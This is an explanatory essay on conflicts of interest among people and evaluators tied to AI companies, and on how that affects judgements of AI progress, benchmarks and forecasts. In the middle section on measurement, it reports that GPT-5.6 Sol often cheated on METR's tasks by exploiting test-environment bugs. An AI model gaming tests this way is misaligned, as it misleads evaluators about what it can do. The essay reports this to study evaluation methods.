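# How ties to several AI companies affect the credibility of judgements about AI progress

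## What counts as a judgement about AI progress, and what counts as a tie

Much of what the public hears about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from people with links to the companies that build it. They may be current or former employees, shareholders, or testers at organisations that need the companies' permission to test their models. These links give them knowledge that outsiders lack, but also something to gain or lose from what they say. Medicine, finance and auditing have dealt with the same problem for decades, mostly calling it conflict of interest. Applying their ideas to AI takes some care, because "AI progress" covers very different kinds of claims and a tie can be anything from a salary to a friendship.

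An invented researcher will serve as the running example. Ruth Hallam does not exist. She has worked at three AI companies (A, then B, then C), still holds shares in A and B, and now advises a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the AI companies that tests their models or checks their claims. She makes three claims:

- a measurement: "C's newest model can take the code and data behind a published paper and reproduce the results";
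- a comparison: "A is ahead of B";
- a forecast: "AI will automate AI research within two years".

### What would settle each claim

The measurement is the easiest to check. Someone with access to C's model gives it a set of papers with their code and data, has it rerun everything, and counts how often the results match. A public test called CORE-Bench works this way. *When AI builds itself* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI systems reproduced roughly 20% of the results in 2024 and came close to a perfect score fifteen months later. Such an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for these evaluations cited in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

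Success on a test is stronger evidence of what a model can do than failure is, since a model can fail because the testers did not draw out its best performance (a task evaluators call elicitation). Even success is limited evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the settings tested.

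"A is ahead of B" is neither true nor false until Ruth specifies a measure and a date. She might mean the best released model, the best internal model, or the speed of improvement, and these can give different answers. The evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) encountered the gap between released and internal models when it studied Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic had estimated that its progress had sped up 1.7 times, while METR's figure was 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed the difference to having counted models that Anthropic had not released. The two numbers are close, and METR's margin of error covers both, but an outsider who ranks companies by their products is still using old information. If Ruth means the internal models, outsiders can check her claim only when both companies release them or open their records.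 That may take months, and the order may have changed by then.

Nobody can judge the forecast "AI will automate most AI research" without a definition of "automate". One candidate is a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes the top two levels. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, it finds the problem, decides what work is needed, and develops, tests and deploys a solution, all without a person. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5. The forecast is therefore a fairly modest extrapolation if "automate" means AL4, but a much larger one if it means AL5.

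Suppose Ruth predicts that one company will reach AL5 for more than half of its research within two years. The prediction could come true early, but it can only fail once the two years are up. If she says "60% likely" and it fails, she may not have been wrong to say 60%. A listener would want to know her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and one forecast cannot show that.

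A listener who doubts the measurement can wait a few weeks for someone to repeat it, but a government deciding now whether to act on the forecast has little to judge it by except the argument and the person making it.

### The kinds of tie

A tie is any link between a person or organisation and an AI company. Medical institutions have long used forms to record similar links to companies. Boyd and Bero reviewed these forms for the World Health Organization in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006). They found questions about employment, research funding, consulting and speaking fees, shares, patents, gifts and loans. Some forms also cover a spouse and children. The period covered ranges from the current calendar year to the past five years plus the next two, which are included to capture future ties.

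The medical list carries over to AI almost whole, with one addition, free access to models and computing power.

| Tie | What happens when the person leaves the company | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Current employment | Ends | None at an AI company |
| Past employment | Remains part of her history; its pull may fade | A, B and C |
| Shares | Stay with her until she sells | A and B |
| Consulting and speaking fees | Stop with the contract, which may outlast the job | None known |
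| Research grants | Run to the end of their term | None known |
| Free access to models | Lasts as long as the company allows it | Possibly, through the evaluator |
| Personal relationships | Continue | Former colleagues at all three |
| Hoped-for jobs | Often begin at this point | Possibly any of the three |

Former employees of a company can therefore still have ties to it. Ruth's salary from A stopped years ago, but her wealth still rises and falls with A's share price.

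Organisations have these kinds of ties too. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* page lists three competitors, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as suppliers of free access and tokens (the units companies use to measure model usage). METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, as NPR reported. It also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff.

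Among individuals, the best-known career across several companies is probably that of Dario Amodei, who worked at Google and at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. He was still its chief executive in November 2026, according to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Moves between a company and an evaluator are closer to Ruth's present position. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critic of the evaluators, collected several:

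- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credited him on a May 2026 report that evaluated OpenAI among others.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the document that accompanied its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce, a nonprofit.
- One evaluator on METR's study of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, on Bak-Coleman's reading of METR's own disclosure.

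None of these cases is evidence that anyone slanted a finding. Such ties are also hard to avoid in a field this small. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of engineered systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

### Having a conflict, being biased and being wrong

The usual definition of conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguished a primary interest, the one a person's professional role sets (a patient's health, the validity of a study), from secondary interests such as income. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on his account in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (National Academies, 2009), which defines a conflict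 of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about the primary one.

When Ruth speaks about AI progress, her primary interest is to give an accurate answer. Her secondary interests include the price of her shares, her chances of another job at C and the goodwill of her friends. The committee regarded most secondary interests as legitimate within limits. It explained that rules focus on money because money is easier to count and regulate, not because it is more corrupting than ambition or friendship.

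Ruth has a conflict under this definition whether or not her shares have ever swayed her. Boyd and Bero, by contrast, describe a conflict as existing when secondary interests "interfere with or influence" a judgement, which would require proof of an effect. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin argues in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that the term had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy well before Thompson and the Institute offered their definitions. The Institute's definition is more practical for a listener, who can find out what Ruth owns but not whether it influenced her judgement.

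A judgement is biased if it actually leans one way. It may favour one company over its rivals, or it may lean towards one answer on a question where all the companies gain or lose together. A judgement is wrong if it doesn't match the world. Conflict of interest, bias and error can each occur without the others. If Ruth says that A is ahead of B because she wants it to be true, and A is in fact ahead, then she has a conflict of interest and is biased, but her claim is correct.

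An error by someone with an interest in the result doesn't show that the interest caused it. In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. The survey covered only 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), so a single answer was worth about six percentage points. Anthropic's interest in the result may have led to the error, or someone may have misread a spreadsheet.

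The opposite case came that autumn, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that an outside forecaster had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Company insiders, who had far more money at stake, had been saying for some time that progress was fast. The comparison is rough, because the forecaster may have been predicting a slightly different quantity and METR's range went down to 1.3. Still, if METR's estimate is about right, the insiders were more accurate despite their larger conflicts of interest.

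The National Academies committee considered the objection that people should ignore the finances and judge the claim itself. It replied that most people who rely on an expert cannot assess the expert's decision, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. It also thought that outsiders cannot in practice establish an expert's motives. The strength of this reply depends on the kind of claim. The objection is a good one for Ruth's measurement, provided that someone else can get access to the model and run the test. It fails almost completely for her forecast, because nobody can check the result for two years.

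### Credibility

Credibility is what a listener can reasonably infer about a claim from the speaker's competence and candour. In Ruth's case, these are whether she would know if the claim were false and whether she would say so. The listener has to infer both, so an honest person can still lack credibility with someone who has no means of telling that she is honest. The National Academies committee made a related point about doctors when it wrote that trust has to rest on "reasonable expectations".

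Ruth has learned from three employers how such companies train and test their models, which is evidence of her competence, but her shares give a listener some reason to wonder about her candour. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly calls for evaluators to have both expertise and independence, and independence there includes holding no equity in the company being evaluated. Independence removes some reasons to doubt an evaluator's candour, but evaluators without ties can still mislead, and having several ties doesn't prevent someone from being scrupulous.

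Her credibility also varies by claim. She may know a great deal about how A tests its models and very little about what B has built since she left. She may have learned from working at all three companies which research tasks are hard to automate, without becoming good at predicting when things will happen.

### Why the companies' own figures raise the stakes

In 2026 these distinctions matter most for judging how much AI research AI systems already do. Public tests of models do not answer that question; the evidence is in the companies' code, internal messages and unreleased models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025. Its report *When AI Builds AI* says the workshop concluded that information on the subject depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Anthropic also says that measuring AI's effect on AI development requires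 direct evidence from within companies like itself.

The series that Anthropic has published are detailed, and mostly its own work from start to finish:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026.
- The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic itself calls almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain in productivity.
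- In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI.
- Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, with another instance of Claude as the judge of success.

The 26% figure comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026. It measures the share of the company's AI R&D work that Claude leads, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the automation level. Anthropic therefore chose the records and used its own product to grade the tasks. According to Campbell's *Anthropic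 says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic suggested that other developers could build the same index from their own data and have third parties validate it. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), was already using the figure as evidence about the whole field, calling it the "clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

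Outside checks exist. A survey of technical staff by METR (2026) in May found a median self-reported speed-up of three times, and a smaller self-reported gain, 1.4 to 2 times, in the value of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on interviews with staff and about eleven weeks of access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees put their own speed-up at as much as twelve times, as Infobae reported.

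This is the best outside evidence so far, but readers cannot check most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He may well be right, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that same month.

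Because readers can't see the evidence, they have to rely on METR's judgement, so METR's free access and its staff's friendships matter as well as Anthropic's shares. Those ties did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

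## Which expertise an assessment needs and how much of it comes from working at AI companies

Ruth's three claims call for different skills, and working at AI companies develops some of them more than others. Her career has probably made her good at getting the best performance out of a model in a test. It has also given her private information about A, B and C, which helps with comparisons and short-range forecasts until it goes out of date. It has probably helped least with her longer-range forecasts.

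### Measuring what a model can do

Suppose someone wants to repeat Ruth's test of whether C's model can reproduce published research. The work takes five kinds of skill:

- elicitation, to give the model the tools, instructions and memory with which it works best;
- test design, to choose papers that are typical of the field and whose results the model has not memorised;
- statistics, to say how far chance could have moved the result (a model that reproduces 40 papers out of 50 has scored 80%, give or take about 11 points);
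- knowledge of the subject, to notice when a result matches for the wrong reason;
- human baselines, to find out how well people do on the same papers under known conditions.

Universities teach most of the expertise an assessment needs. Company staff probably have their largest advantage in elicitation, because they use their companies' models every day and know how their colleagues trained those models.

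Each skill also involves choices, and a single choice can greatly change the result. This happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for the model, which OpenAI launched in September 2026.

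The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes its moves back. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning the testers allowed. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best score in the Standard one.

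According to ARC Prize, the two numbers measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. The Provider Adapter number is probably more useful for judging what a customer could get out of Astra.

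OpenAI's staff had run into the same problem a few weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes their surprise when GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored only 7.8%. They read its attempts and found two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

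An outsider could have made the same changes, since OpenAI offers both settings to developers. The staff had the advantage of finding the low score suspicious and knowing where to look. They also had an interest in a higher score, and people tend to search harder for errors behind a bad result than behind a good one. ARC Prize, an outside tester, later found a large jump in Astra's results from the same kind of change, which supports the technical point.

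Human baselines also depend on choices about method. According to ARC Prize, humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both figures can be right, because the first measures whether people can finish the games at all and the second measures how efficiently a typical person plays. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It set the human standard for each level at the median number of moves among the people who completed it. Leaving out those who gave up probably makes this standard harder to beat. Astra beat it on 96% of levels, but did so in the Provider Adapter harness.

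METR faced a harder choice in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment, and METR detected more of this than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR (2026) reported three results, depending on how it scored the cheating:

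| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The estimates range from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven 40-hour weeks. Counting an attempt as a failure because the model took a shortcut may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The results also depend on whether METR caught all the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model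 cheats.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust, so it relied on expert judgement to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, the company under assessment, had shared with it.

### Comparing two companies

For "A is ahead of B", Ruth needs results for both companies under like-for-like conditions. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how easily a comparison can go wrong even between two models from one company:

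| Model and games | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official score | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games, tested by OpenAI | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, games that ARC Prize does not publish in full | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% then spread. The two scores come from different harnesses, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, so Astra was still far ahead, but by 55 points instead of 92.

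A like-for-like comparison is harder to define between rival companies. A shared harness treats every model the same, but it may suit one company's training methods better than another's. If each company uses its own harness, the results also reflect the skill of the engineers who built it. That is fine for a customer who will use the whole product, but less useful to a researcher who wants to know which model is better. Matching the settings doesn't equalize spending either. Astra's run at maximum effort in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, while its run with reasoning effort set to "none" cost almost $50,000 and scored only 35.2%.

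Ruth knows how A and B prepared their models for tests when she worked at each company, so she may notice a set-up that puts one of them at a disadvantage. She still needs current results from both.

### What people learn inside a company

Some information that would help settle Ruth's claims hardly exists outside the companies. Information about unreleased models is the obvious example, as METR's work on Anthropic showed.

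People who work at AI companies also learn about failed projects. Companies have little reason to publish ideas that did not work, so the public record makes research look more successful than it is. If Ruth watched A try four times to automate a certain kind of experiment and give up each time, she has a reason for doubt that nobody could get from published papers. That reason may be weak if A's models were much worse then.

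Plans for computing power matter because they limit what a company can train next. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers how much slower progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs, including researchers' effort and funding. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most. An employee who knows that her company will have three times as much computing power next year can therefore make a better guess about its next model than someone who has to infer this from building permits and press releases.

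People also pick up skills that are hard to write down. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) distinguish explicit knowledge, such as a company's research strategy, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers improve the performance of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps. Ruth could put explicit knowledge in a memo, if her contract allowed it. Tacit knowledge is more like knowing which of ten settings to try first when a score looks wrong.

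An embedded assessment, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's, provides direct evidence that inside knowledge changes what an assessor finds. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR described one finding as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, as Charnock and colleagues report, so a tester working from outside would probably have missed it.

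The pilot is also some evidence that people can gain such knowledge without working at an AI company. The evaluator worked for METR and reached this finding with three weeks of access. But one person examined one part of one company, so the pilot is weak evidence of how long an outsider would need to judge a whole research programme. METR has since done similar work at OpenAI, again over three weeks and this time with a partner from Redwood Research.

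A former employee may still know better what to ask for. When METR and Redwood investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they had to ask how the company had compiled the data it gave them, and they requested a fuller set of records to make up for the data's limitations. Somebody who had worked with those records could have asked for the fuller set at the start. Few people can do this work, and Charnock and colleagues note that relatively few organisations are qualified to carry out such reviews.

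Working at several companies can teach someone which failures and habits are specific to one company, which a long career at a single company cannot. Suppose a training method failed at A. If A is the only place Ruth has worked, she can't tell whether the method is bad or A's engineers set it up badly. If she then sees it succeed at B, she knows the problem was specific to A. Staff at A may also take it for granted that a new model needs six months of testing, and Ruth will know that C does it in two.

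Three employers are a small sample, and they are not fully independent, because researchers who change jobs take their methods with them. Ruth worked at A, B and C in that order, so a difference between A and C may be due to when she worked there rather than to the companies themselves. The argument that working for several employers improves a person's judgement is plausible, but it rests on reasoning like this rather than on measurements of how such people perform.

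### Why inside knowledge is hard to use and goes out of date

Ruth may know something decisive that she can't disclose, because confidentiality agreements typically still apply after the job ends. She can say "I doubt that A will manage this" but can't describe the failed project that made her doubt it. Her listeners then have to trust her conclusion without seeing all the evidence, as readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic do.

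Employees do not see everything either. A company may restrict an important project to the people who work on it, and a researcher on another team may learn of the results only at the public launch. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators should get the same access as staff who do comparable risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers (people who study whether models behave as their developers intend). They need to specify which employees because "employee-like access" can mean very different things. Having worked at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that someone knew about a particular OpenAI model.

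A former employee's knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in the year after she leaves. The best system might have managed tasks that take a person two hours when she left, and a year later its successors would manage tasks that take 16 hours. After two years, the length would have grown by a factor of 64. Even if doubling takes six months, it would quadruple in a year.

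Her lead over the public may disappear sooner than that. If a company uses its new models internally for four months before releasing them, then four months after she leaves, anyone can use the models she was using on her last day. After that, an outsider who tests each new release may know more than she does about what the company's models can do.

The ARC-AGI-3 results show how fast AI has been progressing. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in the Standard harness. Someone who knew OpenAI's models only up to GPT-5.5 would have thought they could barely play the benchmark's games. ARC Prize itself had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even in games it solved, and Astra's results proved that wrong.

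Some knowledge of a company goes out of date faster than the rest. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies' internal systems change continually as staff fine-tune models and connect them to new tools, so Ruth's knowledge of A's software is probably out of date. But she may still be right about how A's managers react to a disappointing test, or about which parts of research were held up by waiting for experiments and which by writing code. A listener can ask her when she last saw what she is describing, and she can usually answer without revealing anything confidential.

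### Forecasting

A forecaster needs base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. For Ruth's forecast that AI will automate AI research within two years, one useful base rate would be how often AI went from helping with a kind of research task to doing most of it within two years. She also needs good calibration, and her listeners need a record of her past forecasts, scored by someone else. A job at an AI company doesn't automatically provide any of these.

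The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that it is trustworthy only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert needs long practice with feedback on which judgements were right. Experienced firefighters and nurses can meet these conditions, while people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts generally do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that people skilled at one task may not notice when they have moved to another in which they have no skill.

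By this standard, Ruth's hunches about elicitation deserve some trust. She changes a setting, runs the test again and often knows within a day whether she was right, and she has done this hundreds of times. Her hunches about what will happen in two years deserve less, because a ten-year career has room for only five such forecasts in a row, and the field changes so much in that time that the lessons of the first may not apply to the fifth. Her comparisons between companies fall in the middle, because new releases regularly show whether she was right about released models but seldom whether she was right about internal ones.

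The largest survey of AI researchers' forecasts gives little reason to treat research experience as forecasting skill. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 responded, 15% of those reached. Grace and colleagues describe the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", but also think researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

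The answers changed a great deal with the wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But respondents who named a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. For a similar-sounding question, about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the combined forecast was 2116. The forecast for tasks also moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, after hardly changing between 2016 and 2022.

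Grace and colleagues compared respondents in industry and academia on some questions. Both groups gave a median chance of 5% that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of human control. People in industry were slightly more hopeful about the overall effects of machines that outperform people at every task, giving a median chance of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% in academia. Neither citation counts nor years in the field made a significant difference to when respondents expected such machines, but those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected them about 11 years sooner than the rest.

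These comparisons are weaker evidence about company insiders than they seem. "Industry" covers far more than the few companies that build the most advanced models, and people in industry were underrepresented among those who answered. More importantly, the comparisons show how opinions differ, not whose are more accurate, and most of the predicted dates are still in the future. Some of the nearer milestones would be hard to score even now, because outsiders may not know what the best-resourced labs could do. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of those labs could build a system for it within a year, if it chose to.

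The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked questions whose answers will be known sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Institute's panel, which collects forecasts every month from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. The Institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions.

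For one of these questions, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), forecasters predicted the length of software task that the best model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert predicted by the end of the year.

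Inside knowledge would have helped here, because anyone at Anthropic who had worked with Mythos before METR published its result had good reason to give a higher number. But that advantage came from having seen an existing model, and it would have lasted a few weeks or months. It would have helped much less with the panel's question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do, a forecast that nobody will be able to score soon.

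The best comparison so far between the scored predictions of subject experts and skilled forecasters comes from an earlier tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well overall.

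Both the subject experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than participants had predicted on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated progress most. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but a system built by Google did it in July 2025. Longterm Wiki, an online reference with machine-written summaries, reports that the subject experts gave the AI advances that did happen an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

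Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped somewhat, though not enough to make the experts right. The gap is only weak evidence of this, because the AI questions were not separate tests of skill.

They mostly had the same cause, a rapid improvement in language models. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored well on all of them, whether the inclination came from good evidence or from owning shares in an AI company.

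Industry leaders have also made bold forecasts, but often in terms too loose to score. Gizmodo reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Few people would say this happened, but "more intelligent" is vague enough for him to dispute that. The Institute's panel considered a scenario that is at least specific enough to check, in which progress is rapid and, by about 2030, AI outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The same article reports that the panel gave this scenario a 23% chance.

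None of these projects appears to have scored its forecasters by employer, so nobody knows whether people who have worked at AI companies predict AI progress better than other experts, or whether a second or third employer makes a difference. The Institute's panel could start to answer this, since it includes people from both industry and academia and some of its questions resolve within months. The results could favour either group, because closeness to a subject can make people both better informed and more biased, as Danielle Li found among grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health.

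## How a tie to one company can distort a judgement

Li's study of grant reviewers, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), measured the benefit and the harm of reviewers' closeness to applicants in the same decisions. She examined about 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Reviewers cite good researchers more often, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants whom the same number of committee members had cited, but who differed in how many of those members were permanent. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones.

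Applicants close to a larger number of permanent committee members had a better chance of funding than the quality of their work could explain. But the committees were also better at telling these applicants' good proposals from their bad ones. Li estimated quality from later papers and citations, and found that its link to funding was more than 30% stronger for these applicants. She calculated that banning close reviewers would have made the funded research 2 to 3% worse.

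The balance could easily be different for AI. The NIH excludes reviewers with a direct financial interest in an application, and a committee dilutes any one member's bias. But Ruth owns shares in A, and a journalist who asks her about A may not ask anyone else.

### Bias without dishonesty

A biased expert may know the truth and say something else. But people can also be biased without knowing it, through motivated reasoning, in which wanting a certain conclusion affects how they look for and weigh evidence. They come to believe the convenient answer and give it sincerely.

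Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe experiments on how taking a side biases judgement in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Participants read documents from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000, privately guessed what a judge had awarded, and then tried to negotiate a settlement as one side or the other. They earned a bonus for a close guess. Those on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,600 higher on average than those on the driver's side. When participants learned their side only after reading the documents, the gap fell to about $6,900, so most of the bias seems to have arisen while they were reading. In another version, participants who first read a description of the bias expected it in their opponents but did not change their own guesses.

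Professional training doesn't seem to prevent this. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) reports an experiment in which 139 auditors from the largest accounting firms judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined that one of its business partners had. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. The auditors had nothing real at stake, so the experiment can't show how large the effect is in practice, but it suggests that even an imagined client can sway a professional's judgement.

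The accounts were deliberately ambiguous, because motivated reasoning needs some room for interpretation. Assessments of AI leave plenty of room too: a tester could in good faith have counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as either failure or success, with very different results. Forecasts leave even more room for interpretation than such tests do.

### Shares and hoped-for jobs

Shares give their holder a reason to want the company to do well, and the sums can be very large. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity when its shares began trading that November, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the average for the rest is at most about $17 million. Most employees probably have much less than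 the average. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, so the value of the other 90% or more still depended on the later price.

An ordinary employee who owns shares in a trillion-dollar company can hardly move their price with one optimistic remark, so she has little to gain from lying, though she can still want the remark to be true. Shares matter more when the owner's judgement could delay a product, since an unwelcome finding might then cost her money directly.

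Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied a similar conflict in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), which followed companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. The banks that managed these sales, known as underwriters, also employed analysts who advised investors whether to buy the shares. In the first month in which they could comment, the underwriters' analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than other analysts did. Over the following year, the shares they recommended did about 18 percentage points worse than those that other analysts recommended.

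Part of this could be innocent, since a company may choose the bank whose analysts sincerely think most highly of it. Investors who followed the advice would have lost out either way. The comparison with AI is loose, because these analysts' employers earned fees from the companies, while Ruth has only her shares. The analysts' errors were also clear from the share price within a year, but any errors in her forecast may not be clear that soon.

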